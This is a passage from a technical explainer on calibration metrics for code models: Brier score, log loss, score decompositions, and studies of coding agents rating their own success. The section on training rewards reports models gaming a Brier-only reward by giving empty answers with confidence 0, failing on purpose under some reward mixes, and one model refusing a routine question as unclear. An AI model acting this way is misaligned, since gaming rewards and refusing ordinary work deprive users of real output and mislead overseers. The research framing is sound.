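| 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 (the example scorer) | 0.384 | 0.17 | 0.235 | 0.695 |
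| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (the base rate) | 0.500 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.693 |
| 1, 0, 0 (false certainty) | 0.300 | 0.30 | 0.300 | infinite |

Absolute error is lowest for false certainty. ECE is the same for the observed shares and the base rate. The Brier score and log loss are both lowest for the observed shares, but they rank the example scorer and the base rate in opposite orders.

### The logarithmic score

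The logarithmic score, usually called *log loss*, is the most common alternative to the Brier score. Its cost for each program is the negative logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened:

- −ln *p* if the program is correct,
- −ln(1 − *p*) if it is not.

Log loss is also strictly proper. Reporting *p* when the true probability is *q* raises the expected loss by *q* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)), which is zero only when *p* equals *q*. A third strictly proper rule, the spherical score, divides the probability given to the actual outcome by √(*p*² + (1 − *p*)²). Higher spherical scores are better unless the sign is reversed.

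On the example, log loss is 0.695, against 0.693 for always stating 0.5, so by log loss the scorer is very slightly worse than the base rate, although its Brier score is 0.015 better. The two results differ because of the 15 incorrect programs at 0.9. Compared with stating 0.5, each of them adds 0.56 to the total squared error, and each of the 35 correct programs at 0.9 subtracts 0.24. Both totals are 8.4, so they cancel and the group has no net effect on the Brier score. Under log loss, the incorrect programs add 24.1 and the correct ones subtract only 20.6. This net increase of 3.6, together with a smaller increase at 0.6, slightly outweighs the decrease of 5.2 at 0.2.

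The Brier score and log loss differ most when a scorer gives 100% confidence to an incorrect program. That program adds 1 to the Brier total, the most any program can add. It adds infinity to the log loss total, so the average is infinite however good the other forecasts are. Software usually avoids this by moving confidences of 0 and 1 slightly inward, but the log loss then depends on how far it moves them. If one of the 15 incorrect programs had a confidence of 1 instead of 0.9, the Brier score would rise from 0.235 to 0.237. Log loss would rise from 0.695 to 0.741 if the software replaced 1 with 0.999, and to 1.017 if it replaced 1 with 1 − 10⁻¹⁵.

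This is a practical issue for code models because many of them output confidence in round numbers, including 100%. A study that reports log loss should therefore give the limit it used.

A good argument for a severe penalty is that a probability of 100% rules out failure, so a single failure proves it wrong. Log loss can also be interpreted as a measure of evidence. If the labels are independent, a scorer's total log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it assigned to the whole set of labels. The difference between two scorers' totals therefore measures how strongly the labels favour one over the other.

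Benedetti (2010), in *Scoring Rules for Forecast Verification*, argues for log loss and criticizes the Brier score's treatment of very rare and very common events. The objection matters for code because some models now pass nearly every test on some benchmarks. Suppose that one program in 1,000 is faulty but a scorer states a 0.99 probability that each program is correct, implying ten times as many faults. Compared with stating the true probability, this raises the expected Brier score by 0.000081, or about 8%, and the expected log loss by 85%. A tenfold error in the fault rate is important to a team that merges thousands of changes, but it has little effect on the Brier score.

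Benedetti requires a scoring rule to be *local*, meaning that the score depends only on the probability given to the outcome that occurred. With three or more outcomes, log loss and its rescaled versions are the only strictly proper rules that meet this requirement. Here there are only two outcomes, and the probability of passing fixes the probability of failing, so every rule is local and the requirement gives no reason to prefer log loss.

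The main objection to log loss is that it has no upper limit. Gneiting and Raftery (2007), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, cite the economist Reinhard Selten's objection that this builds an unacceptable value judgment into the score. Without a limit, the difference between 0.999 and certainty can matter more than everything else the scorer does. Gneiting and Raftery also show how to construct a strictly proper rule from any strictly convex function, so strict propriety alone isn't enough to choose a rule. The rules also differ in how they weight the decisions that people might base on the confidence.

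Faulty labels are a further reason to prefer the Brier score for code. If a correct program with a confidence of 0.999 fails an unreliable test, it adds 6.9 to the total log loss, as much as ten programs with a confidence of 0.5, but it adds only about 1 to the total squared error, as much as four such programs. A few bad labels among the most confident programs could decide a comparison by log loss. The Brier score is a sensible main measure where labels are imperfect and errors are fairly common. Where failures are rare and the labels are trustworthy, log loss adds useful information, and reporting both takes no extra work.

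### The Brier score as a training reward

Developers can also use a scoring rule to train a model. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many answers, software gives each one a number called a reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more likely. Code suits this method because tests can supply the reward, usually 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. But this reward ignores confidence, so a model that always reports certainty gets the same reward for the same code as one that reports when it is unsure.

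A low Brier score is a bad reward on its own because a model can earn it with wrong code. If the model writes nonsense and states a confidence of 0, its Brier score is perfect. The proof of propriety assumes that the forecaster can't influence the outcome. This is true of a weather forecaster, who can't make it rain, but not of a model that writes the code it is scored on.

In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a model already trained to answer questions correctly and continued training it with the Brier score as the only reward. The model learned to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0. Its accuracy fell to 0%, and its Brier score and ECE were both 0.00.

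Their solution is to reward correctness as well:

reward = *y* − (*p* − *y*)².

A correct answer earns a reward of 1 − (1 − *p*)² and an incorrect one earns −*p*². At a confidence of 0.9, these rewards are 0.99 and −0.81. If the model states its true chance *q* of being correct, its expected reward is *q* − *q*(1 − *q*) = *q*². This rises with *q*, so the model does best by choosing the answer most likely to be correct and stating that answer's chance truthfully.

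Other combinations can lack this property. The table shows the expected reward for a truthful model under four schemes (our calculation):

| Chance that the answer is correct | Brier score only | Correctness and Brier score | Correctness and doubled Brier score | Correctness and log loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | −0.21 | 0.09 | −0.12 | −0.31 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.25 | 0 | −0.19 |
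| 0.7 | −0.21 | 0.49 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.9 | −0.09 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.57 |

A negative value means that the model would get a higher reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0. Under log loss, this happens on any problem hard enough that the model's best answer has less than about a 65% chance of being correct.

Damani and colleagues prove when a combined reward avoids this. If a model honestly states a low confidence *p*, the Brier penalty is (1 − *p*)² when its answer is correct and only *p*² when it is incorrect. The scoring rule therefore penalizes the correct answer more, and the bonus for correctness has to make up the difference. For the Brier score, the difference is 1 − 2*p*, which never exceeds 1, so a bonus of 1 is always enough. For log loss, the difference is ln((1 − *p*)/*p*), which is 4.6 at *p* = 0.01 and grows without limit as *p* approaches 0, so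 no fixed bonus is always enough.

Even a bounded penalty can give a model an incentive to fail on purpose if the penalty is weighted too heavily. In *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration*, Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026) trained a 3-billion-parameter model with a correctness reward of 1 and a doubled Brier penalty. Its accuracy fell to almost zero on one set of mathematics problems, but by less than half a percentage point on another. On the hardest third of a set of reading questions, its accuracy was 9.6%, compared with 21.0% for training on correctness alone. The theory identifies when a model has an incentive to fail on purpose, but does not predict whether training will lead it to do so.

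Log loss can also work if its weight is small. Tan and colleagues reduced the weight to about 0.19, so a model gains by failing deliberately only when its chance of success is below about 1 in 75 (our calculation). Accuracy stayed close to that of training on correctness alone. Damani and colleagues tried log loss at full weight on reading questions and saw no collapse, although accuracy was 59.5%, against 62.1% for the Brier version. In an artificial guessing game where the model was usually unsure, the log version collapsed. It gave an invalid answer with a confidence of 0 almost every time and got none right, while the Brier version got 34.4% right.

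### What training on the combined reward achieved

Damani and colleagues' main experiment used Qwen2.5-7B, a model with public weights, and 20,000 questions that each came with eight paragraphs of text. For two thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed to answer, so the model often had reason to be unsure.

Training on correctness alone gave an accuracy of 63.0% and a Brier score of 0.37, while the combined reward gave 62.1% and 0.21. The score of 0.37 equals the error rate, as it would if the model reported 100% confidence in every answer, and its published confidence distribution shows that it nearly did. The combined reward's 0.21 is only slightly better than the 0.235 the model would get by always reporting its accuracy as its confidence, so most of the improvement came from no longer reporting certainty.

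On six other sets of questions, the average Brier score was 0.46 after training on correctness alone and 0.21 after training with the combined reward. A separate model trained to predict whether answers were correct did almost as well as the combined reward on the original questions, scoring 0.22. It did worse on the other sets, where two versions of it scored 0.27 and 0.32. On mathematics problems, the separate model did better than the combined reward, scoring 0.15 against 0.17.

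Later attempts have not all succeeded. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026), several runs with this kind of reward on trivia questions did not change the model's stated confidence. In the longest run, average confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93 while accuracy was mostly between 0.69 and 0.81. The paper notes that these runs had little tuning. One possible explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen behaviour that the model sometimes shows, and this model may seldom have stated low confidence. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) combines a Brier reward with other rewards for useful confidence, and removing the Brier part made little difference and sometimes helped.

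None of Damani and colleagues' tests involved code, but two studies from 2026 did. In *Confidence Before Answering*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) had a model state its confidence before writing anything else. The reward for a stated confidence *p* is −(*p* − *s*)², where *s* is the share of the model's attempts at the same problem that are correct. A separate reward for correctness applies only to the words of the answer, so the model can't improve its confidence reward by changing the answer. When they instead trained for correctness first and confidence afterwards, the model began to refuse. Asked a routine trigonometry question, it stated a confidence of 0.005 and said the instruction was unclear.

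They also trained a 7-billion-parameter model on programming problems and tested it on two Python benchmarks. Its average Brier score was 0.17, compared with 0.24 for a model trained on correctness alone, and its accuracy was slightly higher, at 78.7% against 76.3%. However, by our calculation, always giving each benchmark's pass rate as the confidence would score 0.18 on one and 0.15 on the other, the same as the trained model after rounding. The model's confidence did contain information, since a randomly chosen correct answer had higher confidence than a randomly chosen incorrect one 71% of the time, but the remaining miscalibration raised the Brier score by about as much as this information lowered it.

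Fan and colleagues tested Damani and colleagues' reward directly on code. They trained Qwen3-8B on 9,500 programming problems, three times with each reward, and averaged the results over four test sets:

| Reward | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 45.5% | 0.395 | 0.418 |
| Correctness only | 58.1% | 0.205 | 0.182 |
| Correctness and Brier score | 55.3% | 0.146 | 0.075 |

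The combined reward improved the Brier score substantially but lowered accuracy by almost three points. The theory doesn't predict this drop because it describes the best possible policy, which training may not reach. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the Brier score after training on correctness alone varied widely between runs. When Fan and colleagues trained on mathematics and tested on code, the Brier scores were 0.308 for correctness only and 0.229 for the combined reward. A constant confidence of 0.5 would have scored 0.25, so only the combined reward produced confidences better than that.

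They argue that part of the remaining error comes from having the model write its confidence as text. After training with the combined reward, the model used only about a dozen different values on code, and often gave correct and incorrect programs the same one. Their alternative adds two tokens to the vocabulary, for high and low confidence, and takes the confidence from their relative probabilities, much as P(True) does with "True" and "False". This number varies smoothly, so training can reduce its squared error directly instead of sampling a number and rewarding it.

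In a single run, this method reached a Brier score of 0.117 and an accuracy of 61.4% on code, compared with 0.144 and 53.9% for the combined reward. The method also gives more weight to answers whose outcome was far from the stated confidence, which explains some of the accuracy gain. Training the same two tokens only through a reward gave a worse Brier score of 0.186, so the direct training helped.

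The squared error in this method compares the model's confidence with a target halfway between the program's label and the share of the model's eight attempts at the problem that were correct. Expected squared error is lowest when the confidence equals the target's average, which here can differ from the program's chance of being correct. If a program has a 0.9 chance of being correct but the model solves that problem only half the time, the best confidence to state is about 0.73 (our calculation from the method's formula). Fan and colleagues accept this bias because the mixed target is less noisy than a single label. Of the mixtures they tried, the even one gave the lowest Brier score on code, although training on the labels alone gave a lower ECE.

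## Splitting the score into base rate, calibration and resolution

The example scorer's Brier score of 0.235 doesn't show how much of the error comes from wrong probabilities and how much from failing to separate correct programs from incorrect ones. Murphy's *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score* (1973) divides the score into three terms, one for the base rate, one for miscalibration and one for how well the forecasts separate the outcomes.

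### Murphy's three terms

Programs with the same confidence form one group. For each group, *w* is its share of all the programs, *p* is its confidence and *o* is the share of its programs that are correct. The base rate *ō* is the average of *o* over the groups, weighted by *w*.

Within a group, a share *o* of the programs have the squared error (1 − *p*)² and the rest have the squared error *p*². The group's average squared error is therefore

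*o*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *o*)*p*² = (*p* − *o*)² + *o*(1 − *o*).

This is the same algebra we used to show why truthful probabilities score best, with the observed share in place of the true probability. For the 50 programs at 0.9, it gives 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25.

Averaging over the groups gives

Brier score = Σ *w*(*p* − *o*)² + Σ *w* *o*(1 − *o*).

The first sum is the *calibration term*, 0.0325 in the example. The second sum, 0.2025, is the Brier score that the scorer would get if it replaced its stated confidence in each group with that group's share of correct programs.

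The second sum also has two parts. Multiplied out, it equals *ō* − Σ *w* *o*². Resolution, the average squared distance between the groups' shares and the base rate, is

Σ *w*(*o* − *ō*)² = Σ *w* *o*² − *ō*².

Adding the two gives *ō* − *ō*², or *ō*(1 − *ō*), which is the *uncertainty term*. The second sum is therefore the uncertainty term minus resolution, and the whole identity is

Brier score = uncertainty term + calibration term − resolution.

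In the example, this is 0.25 + 0.0325 − 0.0475 = 0.235. The groups contribute as follows:

| Confidence | Share of programs | Share correct | Contribution to calibration term | Contribution to resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.0200 | 0.0200 |
| 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.40 | 0.0120 | 0.0030 |
| 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.0005 | 0.0245 |
| All | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.0325 | 0.0475 |

The 20 programs with a confidence of 0.2 account for more than half of the resolution and almost none of the miscalibration, so this scorer is most useful when its confidence is low. In the group at 0.6, miscalibration adds four times as much to the Brier score as resolution subtracts.

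Murphy called the calibration term "reliability", which is confusing because a more reliable scorer has a lower value. The uncertainty term depends only on the labels, so it is the same for any two scorers that rate the same programs, and the difference between their Brier scores comes entirely from calibration and resolution. *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses this to analyse how an AI forecaster can beat the prices on a prediction market, either by separating the outcomes better or by giving probabilities closer to the observed frequencies.

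Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy’s Brier score decomposition*, gives a short proof of the identity and an easier way to think about it. The terms are differences between the Brier scores of three forecasts:

- the scorer's own confidences, which score 0.235,
- the same confidences after recalibration to the observed shares, which score 0.2025,
- the base rate, which scores 0.25.

The calibration term is the amount by which recalibration would lower the Brier score (0.235 − 0.2025 = 0.0325). Resolution is how much lower the recalibrated score is than the score from always predicting the base rate (0.25 − 0.2025 = 0.0475).

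This view helps when nearly every program has a different confidence, as with token probabilities. Researchers then have to sort the confidences into ranges, or bins, and use each bin's average as *p*. Murphy's terms no longer add up exactly to the Brier score, because they use the bin averages instead of the original confidences. The choice of bins also biases the terms. Siegert's differences always add up, but they depend on how the researcher recalibrates. In one of his examples, 27 yearly forecasts of whether a European summer would be warmer than the last have a Brier score of 0.139. With five bins, the calibration term is 0.022 and resolution is 0.125. With a smooth curve instead, they are 0.010 and 0.113. Researchers who publish a split should therefore state which method they used.

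Zhu and Ebert note in a guide to checking weather forecasts that statistical correction can in principle always fix calibration but can't improve resolution. If a scorer gives the same confidence to correct and incorrect programs, no formula applied to that confidence can separate them.

### The skill score and negative skill

The skill score compares a scorer with someone who states the base rate for every program. Since the base rate's Brier score is the uncertainty term,

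skill score = 1 − Brier score / uncertainty term = (resolution − calibration term) / uncertainty term.

The example scorer has a skill score of (0.0475 − 0.0325) / 0.25 = 0.06. If it were perfectly calibrated and had the same resolution, its score would be 0.0475 / 0.25 = 0.19. Miscalibration therefore removes about two thirds of the skill it would otherwise have.

The skill score is negative if the calibration term is larger than resolution. Suppose the scorer had stated 0.95, 0.85 and 0.7 for the three groups instead of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2. It would separate the programs as before, so resolution would still be 0.0475, but the calibration term would rise to 0.1525. The Brier score would be 0.355 and the skill score −0.42. Anyone using these numbers as probabilities would do better to state 0.5 every time. But after recalibration, this scorer would be as good as the original one, with a skill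 score of 0.19.

A scorer with negative skill can also be better than some uninformed scorers. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable*, prove that a proper score of this kind can't give all uninformed forecasts the same expected result. For example, confidences drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1 have an expected Brier score of 1/3 whatever the base rate. At a base rate of 0.5, a scorer with a Brier score of 0.30 beats these random confidences but has a skill score of −0.2. Jolliffe and Stephenson suggest requiring a forecaster to beat the best uninformed forecast, which for the Brier score is a constant equal to the base rate. This is a reasonable standard for code, since a team can easily estimate a base rate from past work.

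They also point out that the skill score is strictly proper only if the base rate comes from other data, though it is approximately proper if the sample is large. A base rate calculated from the same labels gives the constant forecast a slight advantage, because nobody knows that number in advance. The advantage is the square of the error in a team's advance estimate of the base rate. If a team expects 30% of programs to be correct and 35% are, its constant forecast scores 0.2300 instead of 0.2275.

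A single base rate may also be too easy to beat. Siegert argues that the benchmark should be the best forecast available without the system under test. If a team knows that its agent fixes 80% of small bugs and 20% of large ones, it can use those two rates as forecasts, and a scorer that only distinguishes large bugs from small ones would add nothing to them.

### What ECE and AUROC measure

Many papers on code report ECE and AUROC instead of Murphy's terms. The example scorer's ECE is

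0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.17.

ECE measures the same gaps as the calibration term without squaring them, and ignores resolution.

AUROC compares every correct program with every incorrect one. The example has 50 of each, so there are 2,500 pairs. The correct program has the higher confidence in 1,429 pairs, and the two are tied in 792. Each tie counts as half, so AUROC is (1,429 + 396) / 2,500 = 0.73. Random confidence would give 0.5. AUROC depends only on the order of the confidences, so miscalibration that preserves the order doesn't affect it.

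The next table applies all these measures to the same 100 programs, changing only the confidence stated for each group.

| Confidences for the groups of 50, 30 and 20 | ECE | AUROC | Calibration term | Resolution | Brier score | Skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9, 0.6, 0.2 (the example scorer) | 0.17 | 0.73 | 0.0325 | 0.0475 | 0.235 | 0.06 |
| 0.7, 0.4, 0.15 (recalibrated) | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 0.0475 | 0.203 | 0.19 |
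| 0.95, 0.85, 0.7 (more overconfident) | 0.37 | 0.73 | 0.1525 | 0.0475 | 0.355 | −0.42 |
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 (the base rate) | 0 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0 |
| 0.2, 0.6, 0.9 (reversed) | 0.46 | 0.27 | 0.2495 | 0.0475 | 0.452 | −0.81 |

The recalibrated scorer and the two overconfident ones have the same AUROC. The scorer in the last row gives high confidence to the worst programs, so its AUROC is below 0.5, but it has full resolution because someone with labels could reverse its confidences.

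Resolution is an average, so it doesn't show which scores carry the information. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* makes this point about people who judge images of blood cells, and it also applies to code. Suppose one calibrated scorer gives 0.7 to half of the programs and 0.3 to the other half. A second calibrated scorer gives 0.9 to one eighth, 0.1 to one eighth and 0.5 to the rest. Both have a resolution of 0.04. A team that accepts only code with at least an 80% chance of being correct would accept one eighth of the programs using the second scorer and none using the first.

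### Splitting the score by averages and variances

Murphy's split requires the share correct at each level of confidence, which papers often leave out. A different split, which Yates published in 1982, needs only averages and variances. Hebling Vieira (2026), in *An intuitive rearranging of the Yates covariance decomposition*, derives it in two steps. The average of a squared difference equals the variance of the difference plus the square of its average:

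Brier score = Var(*p* − *y*) + (mean *p* − mean *y*)².

Expanding the variance gives

Brier score = Var(*y*) + Var(*p*) − 2 Cov(*p*, *y*) + (mean *p* − mean *y*)².

Var(*y*), the variance of the labels, is the uncertainty term again. Var(*p*) is the variance of the confidences, and the last term is the squared *bias*, the gap between average confidence and the base rate. The covariance measures how far confidence and correctness rise together. For labels of 0 and 1, it equals

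uncertainty term × (mean confidence of correct programs − mean confidence of incorrect programs).

In the example, mean confidence is 0.786 for correct programs and 0.554 for incorrect ones, so the covariance is 0.25 × 0.232 = 0.058. Mean confidence overall is 0.67, so the bias is 0.17. The variance of the confidences is 0.0721, and

0.25 + 0.0721 − 2 × 0.058 + 0.0289 = 0.235.

Squared bias is also part of Murphy's calibration term. The rest of that term measures how much the gap between confidence and the share correct varies from group to group. Here squared bias accounts for 0.0289 of the term's 0.0325, so subtracting 0.17 from every confidence would remove 89% of the miscalibration and lower the Brier score to 0.206.

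The variance of the confidences raises the Brier score, but a scorer can't eliminate it without losing the covariance. Yates advised forecasters to keep the variance as small as their ability to distinguish outcomes allows. Hebling Vieira rearranges the formula to show that a perfect forecast has the same variance as the labels, and suggests matching that variance while keeping the correlation as high as possible.

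That target suits only a scorer that is close to perfect. If the correlation between confidence and label is *r*, the best standard deviation for the confidences is *r* times that of the labels (our calculation). The example scorer has a correlation of 0.43 and the labels have a standard deviation of 0.5, so the best standard deviation for its confidences is about 0.22. The actual value is 0.27, which is slightly too high. To match the labels' 0.5 without bias, a scorer would have to give only confidences of 0 or 1. With the same correlation, its Brier score would be 0.284, which is worse than always giving the base rate.

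### Coding agents that estimate their own success

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, report enough figures to apply Yates's split to coding agents. They had three models, all current at the start of 2026, attempt 100 randomly chosen tasks from SWE-bench Pro. GPT-5.2-Codex solved 35%, Gemini 3 Pro 22% and Claude Opus 4.5 27%.

For each task, another agent running on the same model then estimated the chance of success as a percentage. This agent could read the project's files but couldn't change or run anything. Kaddour and colleagues tried three main versions:

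- Before the attempt, the agent saw only the task and the project.
- After the attempt, it also saw the finished change and had to judge whether it was correct.
- In an adversarial review, it saw the same change but had to look for bugs before giving its estimate.

We calculated the last three columns of the table from the published base rates, biases and Brier scores. They may not add up exactly because of rounding.

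| Model | Estimate | AUROC | Brier score | Brier score of stating the base rate | Squared bias | Confidence variance − 2 × covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Before | 0.62 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.12 | −0.02 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | After | 0.58 | 0.40 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 0.02 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Adversarial | 0.55 | 0.31 | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Before | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.17 | 0.59 | 0.01 |
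| Gemini 3 Pro | After | 0.51 | 0.65 | 0.17 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Adversarial | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Before | 0.64 | 0.34 | 0.20 | 0.14 | 0.01 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | After | 0.55 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Adversarial | 0.64 | 0.26 | 0.20 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Every Brier score in the study is worse than the score from stating the base rate for every task. The lowest, 0.26, is also worse than the 0.25 from stating 50% every time. Skill scores range from about −0.3 for Claude's adversarial review to −3.5 for Gemini's estimates before the attempt. Those estimates averaged 99%, so their Brier score of 0.77 almost equals the failure rate.

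For GPT-5.2-Codex's estimates after the attempt, almost all of the Brier score comes from the base rate and the bias. The uncertainty term is 0.2275 and the bias of 0.39, squared, adds 0.1521, which together make up 0.38 of the 0.40. The remaining 0.02 means that the variation in its confidence made the score slightly worse. Its estimates before the attempt are the only ones in the table for which the covariance term is larger than the variance, so that the variation improved the score.

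Gemini's estimates after the attempt have a different fault. Their mean is 0.77, and confidences with this mean can have a variance of at most 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.18, reached only when they are all 0 or 1. The last column is also 0.18, and an AUROC of 0.51 implies almost no covariance, so Gemini must have stated close to 0% or 100% for nearly every change, with almost no relation to whether the change worked. The published distribution shows most of its estimates near 100%. Correcting only the average would still leave a Brier score of about 0.35, twice the score from always stating the base rate.

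Some of the apparent overconfidence may come from faulty labels. The sample comes from the original SWE-bench Pro, and the audit by Dan and colleagues found that over half of its public tasks have faults that cause correct code to fail. We calculate that if the tests never passed wrong code, they would have had to fail between 53% and 71% of correct changes to explain all of the bias after the attempt. The audit doesn't report how often a faulty task mislabels an attempt, so we can't tell from it how much of the bias is real.

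### Which changes added information

The adversarial review improved the Brier score of all three models, but in different ways. Kaddour and colleagues compared how much the review lowered confidence in changes that failed the tests and in changes that passed. A uniform drop only reduces bias, while a larger drop for failing changes also widens the confidence gap between passing and failing changes, which raises the covariance.

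| Model | Drop in confidence, failing changes | Drop in confidence, passing changes | Change in Brier score | Part due to bias | Part due to covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.12 | 0.11 | −0.09 | −0.08 | about 0 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.18 | 0.05 | −0.14 | −0.14 | −0.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | −0.10 | −0.08 | −0.03 |

We calculated the last two columns, and a change in the variance of the confidences accounts for the difference. For GPT-5.2-Codex, the adversarial review only lowered its confidences. Kaddour and colleagues confirm this by applying Platt scaling, a standard recalibration, to the ordinary review, which lowered its ECE to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the adversarial review. A team with labelled tasks could therefore correct GPT's bias without the adversarial review, which cost $0.52 per task, compared with $0.23 for the ordinary one.

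For Gemini and Claude, the adversarial review seems to have added information. One task required a fix to how the library catalogue OpenLibrary returns a book identifier. The ordinary reviewer gave a plausible one-line change an 85% chance of being correct. The adversarial reviewer found that another function would still leave the identifier out and gave the change 25%, and the change did fail. But even for these two models, most of the improvement in the Brier score came from lower bias, and the difference between failing and passing changes could be due to chance (*p* = 0.18 for Gemini and 0.09 for Claude).

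Seeing the finished code did not help the ordinary reviewers. All three models had a slightly higher AUROC before the attempt than after it, but the differences are only suggestive because they are smaller than the uncertainty. For Claude, the 95% interval runs from 0.49 to 0.78 before the attempt and from 0.42 to 0.67 after it. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible code reassures the reviewer. In a task for the web browser qutebrowser, the agent first gave a 45% chance of success because it might not find the exact name of a setting. After seeing a sensible-looking change, it gave 82%, but the change failed.

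The researchers also took estimates partway through each attempt. Claude's mean confidence fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters, below its success rate of 27%. The drop didn't help identify attempts that would fail, because confidence fell slightly further in those that succeeded (46 points) than in those that failed (38 points). GPT's confidence also fell, and its AUROC stayed near 0.53. Gemini was a possible exception. Its AUROC rose from 0.49 to 0.64, but it had only 22 successes, so the rise could easily be chance.

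Combining estimates could improve the ranking while making the Brier score worse. Taking the higher of the estimates made before and after the attempt gave the best AUROC in the study for GPT (0.68) and for Claude (0.65). It also gave each model its worst Brier score (0.41 and 0.40), because choosing the higher number adds to the overconfidence. Taking the lower number gave better Brier scores (0.32 and 0.30) but lower AUROCs (0.57 and 0.54). A team might prefer the higher number if it has the labels to recalibrate it, but would otherwise be better off with the lower one.

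Having a different model's agent review the code didn't solve the problem either. On 25 tasks, GPT gave its own changes an average 74% chance of being correct and Gemini's 51%, but its Brier scores on the two sets were almost the same, at 0.36 and 0.37. Gemini gave higher estimates to GPT's changes than to its own, so a preference for their own work doesn't explain why both models were overconfident.

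### Ratings of effort and confidence

In *Beyond Confidence*, Bhattacharyya, Khanna and colleagues (2026) applied Murphy's split to models' ratings of their own answers. They gave 12 models 38 tasks from eight fields, including coding, mathematics and understanding people. After each answer, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 10, along with six other things, such as the effort the task took and its own ability to do it. The researchers rescaled each rating to between 0 and 1 and reversed the effort rating, so that low effort counted as a forecast of success.

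These are the results on the harder tasks for four of the models, with our averages over all 12:

| Model | Confidence: calibration term | Confidence: resolution | Effort: calibration term | Effort: resolution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 mini | 0.150 | 0.043 | 0.088 | 0.070 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.046 | 0.045 | 0.013 | 0.054 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.117 | 0.012 | 0.010 | 0.052 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 0.120 | 0.044 | 0.027 | 0.058 |
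| Average of 12 models | 0.202 | 0.020 | 0.042 | 0.046 |

For confidence, the calibration term exceeds resolution in all 12 models, so they all have negative skill, although Claude's is almost zero. For effort, 7 of the 12 have positive skill. As with the coding agents, most of the miscalibration is a uniform bias. Squared bias makes up at least 80% of each model's calibration term for confidence, and 96% of the total (our calculation from the published biases).

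Effort's better calibration is weak evidence in its favour, because an effort rating of 3 out of 10 doesn't express a probability that the answer is correct. Its calibration term depends on whether the rescaled ratings happen to fall near the success rate. Ratings of how pleasant a task was also had low calibration terms in some cases, which Bhattacharyya and colleagues attribute to ratings near the middle of the scale. On the easier tasks, Claude's effort ratings were worse calibrated than its confidence because, once rescaled, they were too far below its success rate.

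The difference in resolution is more convincing, since rescaling doesn't change which answers share a rating. Effort had higher resolution than confidence for all 12 models on the harder tasks and for 10 on the easier ones. One reason is that the models gave the top confidence rating to 37% of their answers but the lowest effort rating to only 6%, and a rating can't distinguish between answers that share it.

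However, these figures pool all eight fields, and a rating can have high resolution just by distinguishing easy fields from hard ones. If a model solves 80% of the tasks in one field and 20% in another, a rating that identifies only the field has a resolution of 0.09. That rating would still be useless to someone who works in a single field and wants to know which answers to check.

Another result suggests that much of the information in the effort ratings is of this kind. Bhattacharyya and colleagues had a separate model, Claude Opus 4.7, rate how difficult each task would be for a language model. They measured how much each self-rating improved a statistical prediction of correctness, on a scale where 0 means no improvement. On the harder tasks, effort added 0.095 to a prediction based on the length of the task description, but only 0.009 to one based on the difficulty rating. The improvement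 from confidence fell similarly, from 0.072 to 0.011. Another model can therefore get most of what the self-ratings add from the task alone, without seeing the answer.

The study doesn't give Murphy's terms for coding alone, but it reports which rating best separated right from wrong answers in each field. On the harder coding tasks, 332 competition problems from LiveCodeBench Pro, confidence was the best rating for more models than any other. Effort did best on average when the researchers grouped these problems with short Python exercises and a text-simplification task. This fits the explanation that effort mainly distinguishes hard tasks from easy ones. The coding labels were also lenient, because the researchers set the cutoff for a correct program at half of the tests.

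## Allowing for sampling error

The example scorer's Brier score of 0.235 comes from 100 programs, and another 100 for similar problems would give a somewhat different score. In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) complains that developers put the highest benchmark score in bold without testing whether chance could explain the lead. Miller treats the problems in a benchmark as a random draw from a much larger population of possible problems. Sampling error is then the difference between the score on the problems drawn and the score on the whole population.

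### An interval for the Brier score

A Brier score is an average of squared errors, so its standard error is

standard error = *s* / √*N*,

where *s* is the standard deviation of the squared errors and *N* is the number of programs. In the example, the squared errors run from 0.01 to 0.81 and have a standard deviation of 0.287, so the standard error is 0.029. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either way, from 0.179 to 0.291. If many evaluators each drew their own 100 programs and computed such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the scorer's long-run score.

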